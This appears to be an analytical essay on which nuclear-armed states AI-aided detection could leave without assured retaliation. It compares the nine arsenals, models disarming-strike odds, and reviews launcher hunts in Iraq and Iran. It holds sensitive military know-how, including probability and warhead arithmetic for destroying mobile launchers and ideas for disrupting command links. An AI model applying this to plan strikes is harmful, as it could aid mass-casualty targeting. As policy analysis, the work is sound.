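# Which nuclear-armed states AI would expose first: arsenal size, detection and the security of retaliation

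## Nuclear retaliation and the nine arsenals compared

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an enemy from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, and since the 1960s nuclear-armed states have relied heavily on hiding them. They send missiles to sea in submarines or move them between hiding places on trucks. Finding a hidden missile requires picking out a faint pattern in large amounts of satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals, which artificial intelligence is good at. If it became good enough to find the hidden missiles, which of the nine nuclear-armed states would be the first to lose its assured ability to retaliate? The United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads, five others have hundreds, and two have tens.

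A state confident in its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons can fall behind a rival in AI without fearing conquest. If it loses that confidence, it has reason to fear conquest again and may take dangerous steps to make its retaliation secure.

Analysts disagree about how likely AI is to undermine secure retaliation. In an interview published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that secure retaliation will probably survive advances in AI, though a very sudden advance could change that. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance. Both arguments mainly concern the great powers. The situation may be quite different for Pakistan facing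 India or North Korea facing the United States, and a force that is safe from one rival may be exposed to another. Ranking arsenals from strong to weak is therefore only a start, and it is more useful to compare pairs of rivals.

### What retaliation requires

A second strike is retaliation by the nuclear forces that survive an enemy's attack. Survivability is the chance that a weapon, or enough of a force, escapes destruction in that attack. A larger arsenal is not necessarily more survivable, since a large force parked at one base could be easier to destroy than a small one that keeps moving.

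A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. Pimpale notes that military planners have considered such attacks for decades because a successful one could decide a war between great powers within hours of starting it.

Winter-Levy describes an old dispute over how much of an enemy's arsenal a strike would have to destroy to be worthwhile. The prevailing academic view is that destroying nine tenths of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would gain the United States nothing worth having, since the remaining tenth would still devastate it. The American government has long taken a different view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even a partial success is worth planning for. Better sensors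 will not settle the dispute, because how much damage a country would accept is a political judgement. The choice of standard affects which states count as exposed. By the academic standard, a state is safe until its enemy can be nearly certain of destroying its whole arsenal. Under damage limitation, exposure is a matter of degree and begins much earlier.

A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can try to fire them after the attack is detected and before it lands, which is called launch on warning. A land-based missile takes less than thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, satellites must detect the heat of the launch, a second kind of sensor such as radar must confirm it, officials must reach the leader, the leader must decide, and the order must reach the crews. Russia and the United States both require detection by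 two independent methods before they authorise a launch, to guard against false alarms, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

Predelegation gives subordinate commanders authority in advance to fire nuclear weapons under set conditions, in case the leader is dead or out of contact. Russia normally keeps much tighter control. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, analysts believe that only three people hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch, and an order from President Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. This makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also means an attacker has only a few people to kill or cut off. Winter-Levy lists delegation among the measures that could make retaliation more secure but lead to more accidents.

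The last distinction is between deployed warheads, which are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and stored warheads, which are in central depots. Crews would have to prepare a stored warhead before anyone could fire it, say by installing components and loading it on a launcher. That takes longer than a missile's flight, so a state that keeps all its warheads in storage cannot launch on warning in peacetime, even if its radars detect an attack. Its second strike depends on the depots surviving or on having enough notice to empty them.

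A deployed warhead is ready to use, or nearly so, but it may be at a location that every rival knows. The term "deployed" includes weapons on submarines in port. It also includes bombs and cruise missiles at bomber bases, because crews can load them quickly, although the aircraft do not normally carry them. Britain has about 120 deployed warheads, but only about 40 are at sea on a normal day.

### The nine arsenals

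The table gives the standard public estimates for January 2026, from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The stockpile includes deployed and stored warheads but not retired ones awaiting dismantlement, of which Russia and the United States each have more than a thousand. The split of Russia's land-based missiles between silos and mobile launchers comes from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a more detailed table from the same group of researchers.

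In the basing column, a silo is an immovable, hardened underground launch tube that satellites can see. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile, and survives by moving and hiding. A missile submarine is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 missiles in silos; 14 missile submarines; 65 bombers; fighter aircraft, some at bases in Europe |
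| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 126 missiles in silos; 198 mobile launchers for long-range missiles; 13 missile submarines; 60 bombers; many shorter-range weapons |
| China | 620 | about 34 | about 340 silos; about 430 mobile launchers, 300 of them for a missile that also has a conventional role; 6 missile submarines; 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines; 50 aircraft |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines |
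| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 mobile launchers; 3 missile submarines; 48 aircraft |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | 126 mobile launchers; 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | none | 50 launchers for land-based missiles; 5 diesel-electric submarines, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles; 50 aircraft |
| North Korea | about 60 | none | mobile launchers in uncertain numbers; no operational submarine-launched missiles |

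The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads and nearly 90 per cent of the deployed ones. The ranking of the other seven states depends on the measure used. China has more than twice as many warheads as France, but France has about eight times as many deployed. China also has more launchers than warheads, because many of the launchers are also used for conventional missiles and Kristensen and Korda assign only about 150 warheads to the 320 launchers in China's newest type of silo.

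Warheads ready for launch are spread even more unevenly. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all are American or Russian, while France and Britain have smaller numbers.

A surprise attack in peacetime, the situation the table describes, would therefore catch most of the smaller Asian arsenals in their depots. An attack after weeks of rising tension might not, because the defender would probably have moved warheads to the launchers and sent the launchers into the countryside. AI-aided tracking of moving targets would matter more in that case.

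### How far to trust the figures

A number like 1,796 looks like the result of a count. It is a sum of estimates. Kristensen and Korda work from satellite images, official statements and the amounts of plutonium and enriched uranium that each state has probably produced. For Russia and the United States they could once check their work against declarations under New START, the treaty that capped both countries' long-range forces. Russia has supplied no figures since September 2022, when it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, and the treaty expired in February 2026. (The treaty figure was lower partly because its rules counted one warhead for each bomber and ignored the weapons stored at bomber bases.)

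In their work on Russia, Kristensen and colleagues say they trust their estimates most for the United States, Britain and France, less for Russia, and less again for China, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. The last group contains most of the small arsenals, where an error of a few dozen warheads could change which states AI would expose first. The better-documented arsenals are also becoming harder to track. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its stockpile and no longer disclose the size.

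A small uncertainty about an arsenal can matter more than a large one. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads, against the 4,400 in the table. The gap of 200 is bigger than India's whole stockpile, but it hardly affects whether Russia could retaliate. The uncertainty about India's deployed warheads is much smaller but matters more. The estimate of about 12 assumes that one submarine now sometimes patrols with nuclear weapons aboard. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a web page since updated for 2026, lists zero deployed warheads for India in the main table and mentions the possible submarine in a note. An attacker would have to find the submarine if it does carry nuclear weapons on patrol, but otherwise every Indian warhead is normally on land.

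China's figure of 34 is equally tentative, and Kristensen and Korda attach "considerable uncertainty" to it. It rests partly on American intelligence reports that some missile units go on heightened readiness during exercises, and partly on private remarks by American officials that submarines on patrol might be carrying armed missiles. North Korea may have produced material for at least 90 warheads, and the estimate of 60 is a judgement about how many it has assembled. There is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles, which matters if the rival is the United States rather than South Korea or Japan.

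Kristensen and Korda produce the estimates for SIPRI, the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so the agreement among these publications adds little independent support. The team acknowledges that governments and outside analysts cite each other's figures until an estimate looks better founded than it is, and that much of the information about Russia comes from the US military, which tends to assume the worst case. Still, nobody has published a better set of estimates, and the broad differences in arsenal size are far larger than any plausible error.

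Israel belongs in the table because it is almost certainly one of the nine nuclear-armed states, but it is hard to compare with the others, and any judgment about its exposure would be mostly guesswork. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and Kristensen and Korda write of a "unique lack of publicly available information" about them. Israel may have made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads. The estimate of 90 warheads depends on guesses about how many aircraft and missiles have a nuclear role, and on estimates by American intelligence. Analysts assume that the warheads are in storage, but know little about where or how Israel would disperse them. Israel's most obvious adversary, Iran, is not one of the nine, so the contest between them has no close parallel in the other pairs.

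### Three ways to defeat retaliation

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani names three ways an attacker could prevent a second strike. The attacker could destroy the weapons before they are fired, cut the command links that would carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles in flight. AI might help with all three, but it would have to solve different problems for each.

To destroy a country's nuclear weapons, an attacker must find every submarine and mobile launcher, then hit them and the silos and bases it already knows about at nearly the same time, before any survivors can fire. A few misses could be ruinous. An American submarine carries twenty missiles with four or five warheads each, so one that escaped could deliver 80 to 100 warheads. The British submarine on patrol carries about 40. The attacker also cannot rehearse the strike. Lalwani asks what a president would make of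 an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president who believed it would be risking whole cities on a method that had never been tested in a real attack.

The second way is to attack nuclear command and control rather than the weapons themselves. Command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications used to decide on and send a nuclear order. In the United States it comprises more than 150 systems, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most likely way for AI to threaten these systems, and also the hardest to assess from outside. But submarines may still be able to retaliate after losing contact with headquarters. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that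 a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

Interception begins only after the defender has launched its missiles, which travel at about twenty times the speed of sound, perhaps among decoys that cost much less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that American defences could probably stop a single long-range missile but that their success rate would fall steeply against a large salvo.

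None of the three has to succeed completely if the attacker can combine them. Winter-Levy makes this point about cyberattack, which might delay an order long enough for the attacker to find more of the launchers. The same reasoning applies to missile defence, where arsenal size does matter. Suppose that a first strike destroyed nine tenths of a force. Russia would have about 180 deployed warheads left, far more than any existing defence could stop. North Korea would have six of its 60 left, and some of those might never reach a launcher. A defence that 180 warheads would overwhelm might have a fair chance against six or fewer. Nine tenths is only illustrative, and whether an attacker could destroy that share depends less on the number of warheads than on how many separate locations it would have to find.

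## Why hiding places matter more than warheads

Suppose one country keeps forty warheads on a single submarine, as Britain does on a normal day, and another spreads forty over forty trucks. Suppose also that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying any one submarine or truck. On average, four warheads survive in each country. But the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of wiping out the submarine force completely, and only about a 1.5 per cent chance of wiping out the trucks. (Real submarines are far harder to find than trucks; the example changes only the number of targets.)

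A hiding place is a target, such as a submarine at sea or a dispersed launcher, that an attacker must find separately. N is the number of hiding places, and p is the probability that the attacker finds and destroys any given one. If the results are independent, meaning that a hit or miss on one target doesn't change the odds on the others, the chance of complete disarmament is p^N. The expected number of survivors is N(1 − p).

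| Hiding places (N) | p needed for a 90% chance of complete success | Chance of complete success if p is 99% | Expected survivors if p is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | about 99.0% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | about 99.9% | 37% | 1 |

An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything can tolerate a failure rate of one in ten against a single hiding place, but only about one in a thousand against each of a hundred. Better detection alone may not achieve that, because the failure rate also depends on whether the weapons work. Suppose AI found all 100 launchers and each of the attacker's missiles worked 95 per cent of the time. With one missile per launcher, the chance of complete success would be 0.6 per cent. With two, it would be about 78 per cent, so the attacker needs many spare warheads as well as good sensors.

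The academic standard for a worthwhile strike depends on p^N, the probability of destroying all N targets. An attacker trying to limit damage cares instead about how many targets survive and how many warheads they carry, since one surviving submarine with forty warheads is much worse than one surviving truck.

The nine nuclear-armed states rank differently by hiding places than by warheads. Silos don't count as hiding places, although they give an attacker more targets. Britain has more warheads than Pakistan, but on a normal day it has only one hiding place at sea. Pakistan's peacetime hiding places are its depots, but if it loaded its 126 mobile launchers and sent them into the countryside, it could have more than a hundred. Convincing decoys would raise the effective number further without adding warheads.

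A large arsenal cannot always make up for a high chance of being caught. One submarine that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of catching is safer than a hundred trucks that each have a 99 per cent chance of being caught.

### When one discovery exposes everything

Assuming that each launcher is detected independently makes the defender look safer than it is. Submarines of one class have the same hull and machinery, and truck crews follow the same manuals, so whatever gives one away may give away the rest.

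Let c be the probability that a single breakthrough exposes the entire force to destruction. The attacker can succeed through the breakthrough or, failing that, by destroying the targets one at a time, so its chance of complete success is c + (1 − c)p^N. If c is 10 per cent and p is 90 per cent, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance against ten hiding places and a 10 per cent chance against either a hundred or a thousand. Adding hiding places cannot reduce the attacker's chance below c. The average number of survivors barely reflects this danger. For a force of a hundred, allowing for the breakthrough lowers the average only from ten to nine, but raises the chance of losing everything from about one in 38,000 to one in ten.

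A defender may not know that the breakthrough has happened. Winter-Levy pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that rivals would notice a vast new network of underwater sensors, but not software for interpreting intelligence the United States already collects. Some weaknesses would also take decades to repair. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia class, the new American missile submarine. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century.

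Pimpale raises a different, financial objection to building more of the same. If AI lets the leading state design and manufacture weapons cheaply, a new silo may cost the defender more than the attacker pays for the missiles or interceptors that cancel it out.

Adding a second type of basing protects a force better than adding more of the first. If a force has both submarines and trucks, and each has an independent 10 per cent risk of being exposed by a breakthrough in detection, the chance that both are exposed is 1 per cent. The strategist Bernard Brodie made a similar argument about American land-based missiles in 1978, which Loss (2019) quotes in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* He thought no sensible opponent would attack them without high confidence of destroying most of the country's other nuclear forces at the same time. A breakthrough in detection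 would leave silos no worse off, because their owners do not rely on hiding them.

But the risks may well be related. Pimpale expects that one large constellation of radar satellites could detect both submarine wakes and mobile launchers. A 5 per cent chance of a shared failure like this would raise the 1 per cent in the example to about 6 per cent. A second basing type therefore helps most when an attacker would need quite different sensors and weapons to defeat it.

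### Exposure to a particular rival

Both p and N depend on the attacker's forces as well as the target's. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, told a White House meeting that the United States had no disarming capability against the Soviet Union but did have some against China, according to minutes quoted in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* (Wu, 2013). The same American satellites, missiles and bombers had very different odds against the two arsenals.

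Geography can also make exposure one-sided. Winter-Levy recounts that the US Navy was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, while American submarines sailed straight into the open ocean. Two fleets of the same size could have had different chances of survival.

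N depends on the rival because a surviving weapon threatens retaliation only if it can reach the attacker. In the mid-1980s China had about 120 land-based missiles, according to figures in Wu (2013), *Certainty of Uncertainty*. Most could hit targets in the Soviet Union, but only two had the range to hit the continental United States. To protect its cities, the United States would have had to find only those two missiles, while the Soviet Union would have had to find more than a hundred. A ranking of forces from safe to exposed would therefore have had to be different for each rival.

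### How much doubt is enough to deter

Many strategists hold that deterrence needs assured retaliation. Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, defines this strictly, as having some weapons that would survive to retaliate even after a surprise peacetime attack on forces at their normal readiness. Wu lists four ways to achieve it. A state can build a very large arsenal, keep at least one very quiet submarine always at sea, hold silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or keep its mobile launchers moving at random. China did none of these in 2013, and Wu asked why it had still been able to deter anyone.

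Wu's answer is "first strike uncertainty", a term from the political scientist Devin Hagerty. For deterrence to work, the attacker's leaders need only doubt that they can destroy all the victim's nuclear weapons before it retaliates. Wu defines this uncertainty as the probability that the attacker will suffer retaliation, which is one minus the probability of complete disarmament, provided that a surviving weapon can be fired and get through. American planners build more weapons to overcome uncertainty, whereas China, in Wu's account, relies on it to deter attack with fewer.

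Some doubt about whether a country could retaliate is not always enough to deter its rivals. In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack, although China already had nuclear bombs and a few missiles. Wu argues that Moscow was deterred by the prospect of an endless guerrilla war rather than by these weapons. By the mid-1970s, Wu thinks, both superpowers believed that China could retaliate. China had achieved this with about 25 mobile missiles that needed liquid fuel, a convoy of service trucks and about four hours of preparation. Chinese leaders took another ten years to believe it, because they knew how heavily the crews depended on outside technicians. Wu considers this difference in belief stabilising, since each side was cautious about the other's strength and realistic about its own.

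The threshold looks very low, but it depended heavily on the sensors of the time. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 25 independent launchers has about a 7 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the chance per launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 78 per cent, with no change in the defender's force. Wu found no record of how foreign governments judged China's forces after the mid-1970s. Wu assumed that if the technology of that time had not given those governments confidence in a disarming strike, later technology would not either, an assumption that AI-aided detection directly challenges.

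Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, think instead that China does aim at assured retaliation, and that threats to the survival of its missiles may push it to enlarge its force or adopt a riskier posture such as launch on warning. The growth of the Chinese stockpile from about 240 warheads, the estimate Wu used, to 620 fits their account better than one in which China is content to leave an attacker in doubt about retaliation. Still, nobody had attacked China's forces, even though Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled such attacks and again found its retaliation far from assured.

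How much doubt is enough to deter an attack also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build advanced AI, includes a condition for a nuclear first strike. Without the fixed cost that the paper also includes, attacking is worthwhile only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D, where π is the chance of complete success, V is the value of success and D is the damage from failure. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the gain must be worth more than a ninth of the damage, and few gains are worth that much if failure means losing several cities.

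The calculation assumes that a leader who waits will be safe. In a severe crisis, the leader may think the enemy is about to fire, so waiting would also mean losing cities. Loss argues that a "good enough" strike could then seem justified. An arsenal that is secure enough in peacetime might therefore be too exposed in a crisis, even if p had not changed.

### A strike nobody can rehearse

On 21 October 1962 President Kennedy asked his commanders about bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Defense Secretary McNamara's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), published by Teaching American History, record that the Americans had located about 30 missiles and assumed, from the number of trips a Soviet ship had made, that about 48 were on the island. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the best he could offer was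 to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. That would have left about three known missiles and 18 that the Americans had not found, although few of the missiles were operational yet.

The CIA director's record of the same meeting, McCone (1962), *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, gives the 90 per cent as the probability that a strike would destroy all the missiles. These claims are very different, because if each of 30 missiles independently had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 30 would be about 4 per cent. One of Kennedy's advisers later recalled in Time that the air commander, General Walter Sweeney, had said "one or two or five" might be left. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Doubt about the strike was one reason, but his brother Robert also objected that it would resemble Pearl Harbor and could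 lead to general nuclear war.

An AI system might have found the other 18 missiles. But a list of detected targets cannot show that none were missed. The Americans knew they were missing some only because they had a separate estimate based on the shipping. Public estimates of several of today's smaller arsenals are too rough to provide that check, and secret estimates may have gaps too.

Testing the system would not remove the doubt. Loss argues that nobody can validate AI for a disarming strike without using it on the real problem, which means risking nuclear war. Perfect results in simulations guarantee nothing against an enemy trying to fool the algorithm. Loss wrote in 2019, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, but better software does not make the real attack easier to test. Being 95 per cent confident that a system succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time requires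 about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. An attacker can practise parts of the job in peacetime, such as following one submarine or finding its own trucks on a training range, but not destroying every target at once in wartime, after the enemy's crews have changed their habits.

Even a real attack may not reveal how well the method worked. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about eighty of Iraq's mobile missile launchers. An official survey that Loss quotes could not confirm any of these and concluded that the aircrews had probably hit mostly decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on their sensors.

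A leader can include this doubt in the calculation. Let q be the probability that the system has missed something, either because the enemy has deceived it or because it has no data on one kind of launcher. The chance of complete success cannot exceed 1 − q, however high the chance of destroying each target on the list. If the leader thinks there is one chance in ten that the list is incomplete, even perfect weapons offer at most a 90 per cent chance of complete success.

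Doubt about whether a first strike would succeed protects the defender only if the attacker's leader takes it seriously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people overestimate its performance and become less likely to look for its errors. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. An overrated AI system could therefore remove the attacker's doubt even if every submarine and launcher remained as well hidden as before.

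## How AI could help find mobile missile launchers

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must complete five steps. A sensor has to detect a vehicle, and a person or program has to identify it as a launcher rather than, say, a fuel tanker. Sensors then have to track it while someone passes its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the launcher drives away. The probability p of destroying one hiding place is the product of the chances of success at each step. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time once the previous one has succeeded, p is only 77 per cent.

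AI can speed up every step except the last. During the Cold War, satellites passed over a target only occasionally, and reports from agents were rare. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects a modern attacker to combine drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and satellites, so that one sensor or another keeps detecting the launcher. Bracken thinks no single sensor would be enough. The attacker would need AI to aim the sensors, find the launchers in the data and send their positions to weapons.

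Suppose a program detects that several phones have left a missile garrison together. It could direct a radar satellite to image the nearby roads, compare the image with last week's, and give an analyst three trucks to examine instead of three thousand. With years of data on the unit's exercises, it might also predict which road the crew would take next.

Identifying launchers is hard because other heavy vehicles vastly outnumber them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other heavy vehicles. A program that flags 99 per cent of the launchers, and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the other vehicles, would produce 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false. The attacker could check each alarm with a second sensor, but that takes time, and the launcher may be moving.

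AI is also limited to the images that sensors collect. If a satellite passes once an hour, its latest picture is half an hour old on average, however fast the software is. If a launcher is in a tunnel, the picture doesn't show it, and the software has to rely on indirect evidence such as tyre tracks and supply trucks. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accept that machine learning could help locate launchers by sifting large amounts of data, but caution that a disarming strike needs the results in real time.

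### How far a launcher can drive

A launcher travelling at speed v could be anywhere within a distance vt of where it was last seen, where t is the time since the sighting, so the attacker has to search or destroy an area of π(vt)². At 20 km/h, a launcher last seen 30 minutes ago could be up to 10 km away, in an area of about 314 square kilometres. If it was last seen six minutes ago, it could be up to 2 km away, in an area of about 13 square kilometres, so cutting the delay by a factor of five cuts the area by a factor of 25.

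The difference could determine whether an attacker has enough warheads. Suppose one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, an area of about 28 square kilometres. One warhead would more than cover the smaller circle. The larger circle would take at least twelve, and more in practice because the blast circles have to overlap. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take 100 warheads in the first case and at least 1,200 in the second, out of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed.

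However, the delay also includes the weapon's flight time. If analysts take ten minutes to find a launcher in an image and a missile takes twenty to arrive, the total is 30 minutes. An AI system that does the analysts' work in one minute cuts the total to 21 minutes and the area from 314 to 154 square kilometres. That reduction is useful but far smaller than 25-fold. To achieve the full reduction, the attacker must either correct the missile's aim in flight or keep weapons much closer to the target. A drone overhead that can strike within a minute has to cover only about a third of a square kilometre.

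The circle is a simplification, because launchers are heavy and many have to keep to roads. On a single straight road, the launcher in the example could be anywhere along 20 km after half an hour and 4 km after six minutes, so a fivefold cut in delay shrinks the stretch to search only fivefold. Prediction can also make up for delay. If AI can work out which quarter of the circle the launcher is in, the search area shrinks by as much as if the delay had halved. But if the crew chooses its route at random, there is no pattern for AI to learn.

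### What it would take to watch from space

An attacker who cannot fly drones over enemy territory has to rely mainly on satellites. Radar is the obvious sensor because it works at night and through cloud. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, models what a radar system would need to track launchers well enough to attack them.

MacDonald first reviewed what different kinds of radar can do and worked out a scheme for tracking a moving vehicle. MacDonald then designed several satellite constellations and ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a scenario many times with random variations, to see how often each constellation detected the launchers. MacDonald used another model to estimate how uncertain the seeker would be about each launcher's position, then covered the area of uncertainty with the blast circles of attacking warheads, much as in the calculation above. MacDonald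 applied the method to two opponents based on real nuclear forces, one a peer of the attacker and the other weaker.

MacDonald found that tracking mobile missiles would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on the conditions, and that the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that the defender could defeat it with several countermeasures that were cheap or already available. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to endanger mobile missiles enough to upset the nuclear balance.

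The price is probably the part of this result that will go out of date first, and the cost objection may well have weakened since 2021. If mass production cut the price tenfold, to $30 billion, a great power could afford it, though Pakistan or North Korea could not. AI might also reduce the number of satellites needed, by recognising a launcher that had dropped out of view between two passes or by predicting where it would reappear. But MacDonald's conclusion also rests on countermeasures, and that objection still stands in part. Better software might overcome some kinds of deception, for instance by comparing a suspected decoy's radar image with its heat and radio traffic. But if a countermeasure hides the launcher from radar altogether, neither cheaper satellites nor better software can recover the missing signal.

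Keir Lieber and Daryl Press were much gloomier about mobile missiles in 2017. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief based on their longer article, argues that better sensors are eroding the protection concealment gave, just as better accuracy has eroded the protection of silos. They point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors than in 1991, intercepts a wider range of signals, and gets the results to commanders faster. They concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also think a combination of technologies could allow an attacker to track mobile launchers continuously.

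The two sides partly address different questions. MacDonald's thesis examines whether satellite radar could track mobile launchers, while Lieber and Press consider every sensor together, including some that must be close to the target. They disagree more deeply about how well the defender hides. In a 2023 talk that considered several sensors working together, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argued that other scholars tacitly assume missile crews operate badly and so greatly underestimate how hard they are to track. MacDonald is probably right about crews that know what the enemy can see and have trained to avoid it. The best available evidence on whether real crews are that good comes from wartime campaigns against conventional missiles.

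### Iraq in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles, using perhaps 36 mobile launchers. The American-led coalition controlled the air within days, but it had no confirmed kills of launchers from the air. It had used nearly a fifth of the missions flown by the F-15E, one of its best strike aircraft, to search for them. *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* (Stanley 2006), a US Air Force thesis, recommended sensors that could watch continuously and tell a launcher from other vehicles before an attack.

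*Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer secretaryrofdefenserock, draws on the official American survey of the war and later military studies to show where attempts to find and attack launchers failed. Pilots saw a missile take off on 42 occasions but kept the launch site in view long enough to attack it on only eight. Even with a launcher's exact coordinates, aircrews in a prewar test found it less than half the time, and finding one was almost impossible unless its missile was standing upright.

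The search did slow Iraq's missile fire, from 49 launches in the first ten days to 39 in the next thirty. The survey attributed the drop to disruption of the crews' routes and routines, not to the loss of launchers. The rate of fire rose again in the last two weeks.

Analysts disagree on how relevant the Scud hunt is to a nuclear war. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites an argument by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that the available intelligence and the stakes would be very different in a nuclear war. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, had called the Scuds "militarily irrelevant", and nobody had prepared a plan to hunt the mobile ones. A state preparing a disarming strike would study the enemy's launchers for years.

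### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel prepared for years before it attacked Iran in June 2025. According to CSIS, its intelligence services infiltrated the Iranian military and smuggled attack drones into the country. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes how Israel had also spent more than a year weakening Iran's air defences, beginning with a strike on the radar of a Russian-made S-300 battery in April 2024. Within a few days of attacking, the Israeli air force claimed that it had full control of the air and had destroyed 120 launchers.

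Control of the air shortened the last step. Iran kept many of its missiles in "missile cities", networks of tunnels under mountains, and planned to drive the launchers out to fire. Israeli aircraft and drones waited above, hit launchers on the move and collapsed tunnel entrances, trapping the rest inside. Israel's military said that in one night it struck more than 20 missiles minutes before launch (IDF 2025). The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported during the fighting that Iranian salvoes had shrunk from about 40 missiles to a handful. Iran still fired about 500 missiles in twelve days.

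Nobody outside Iran knows how many launchers remained. The Israeli military estimated that it had destroyed about 250, or two thirds, leaving about 100, according to The Times of Israel. But Israel National News carried a report that put a similar number at 55 per cent of the total, which would leave about 200. The number left is what matters for retaliation, and it doubles because the two reports use different estimates of the original force. Israeli air force officials quoted in ynet's *'We removed the missile threat' yet Operation Rising Lion fell short* said that Iran had recovered its prewar position within six months.

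The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and fought until a ceasefire in April. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), a Financial Times report, describes how the crews operated while being hunted. A crew could load a missile and enter its flight data inside the tunnel in as little as an hour. It needed about ten minutes to set up and fire at a site it had prepared in advance, but could need another thirty minutes on an unfamiliar roadside. Satellites detected the heat of the launch and sent the position to aircraft and drones, and the crew had to pack up and hide a 20-metre vehicle before the aircraft and drones arrived. One analyst estimated that crews could expect to survive only days.

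Several sources report estimates of how many of Iran's missile launchers survived at different points in the war. The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) gives an Israeli figure from the second week. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, compares American and Israeli estimates from about five weeks in. The Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* and a ynet report relay American estimates made after the ceasefire.

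| Date | Whose estimate | Launchers left | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israel | about 100 | after about 250 destroyed | The Times of Israel |
| 11 March 2026 | Israel | about 160 of 500 | operational launchers, mobile and fixed | The Algemeiner |
| Early April 2026 | Israel | 20–25% | excludes launchers trapped underground | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April 2026 | United States | about half | may include launchers trapped underground | Britzky and colleagues |
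| May 2026 | United States | 70–75% | mobile launchers | Oman Observer; ynet |

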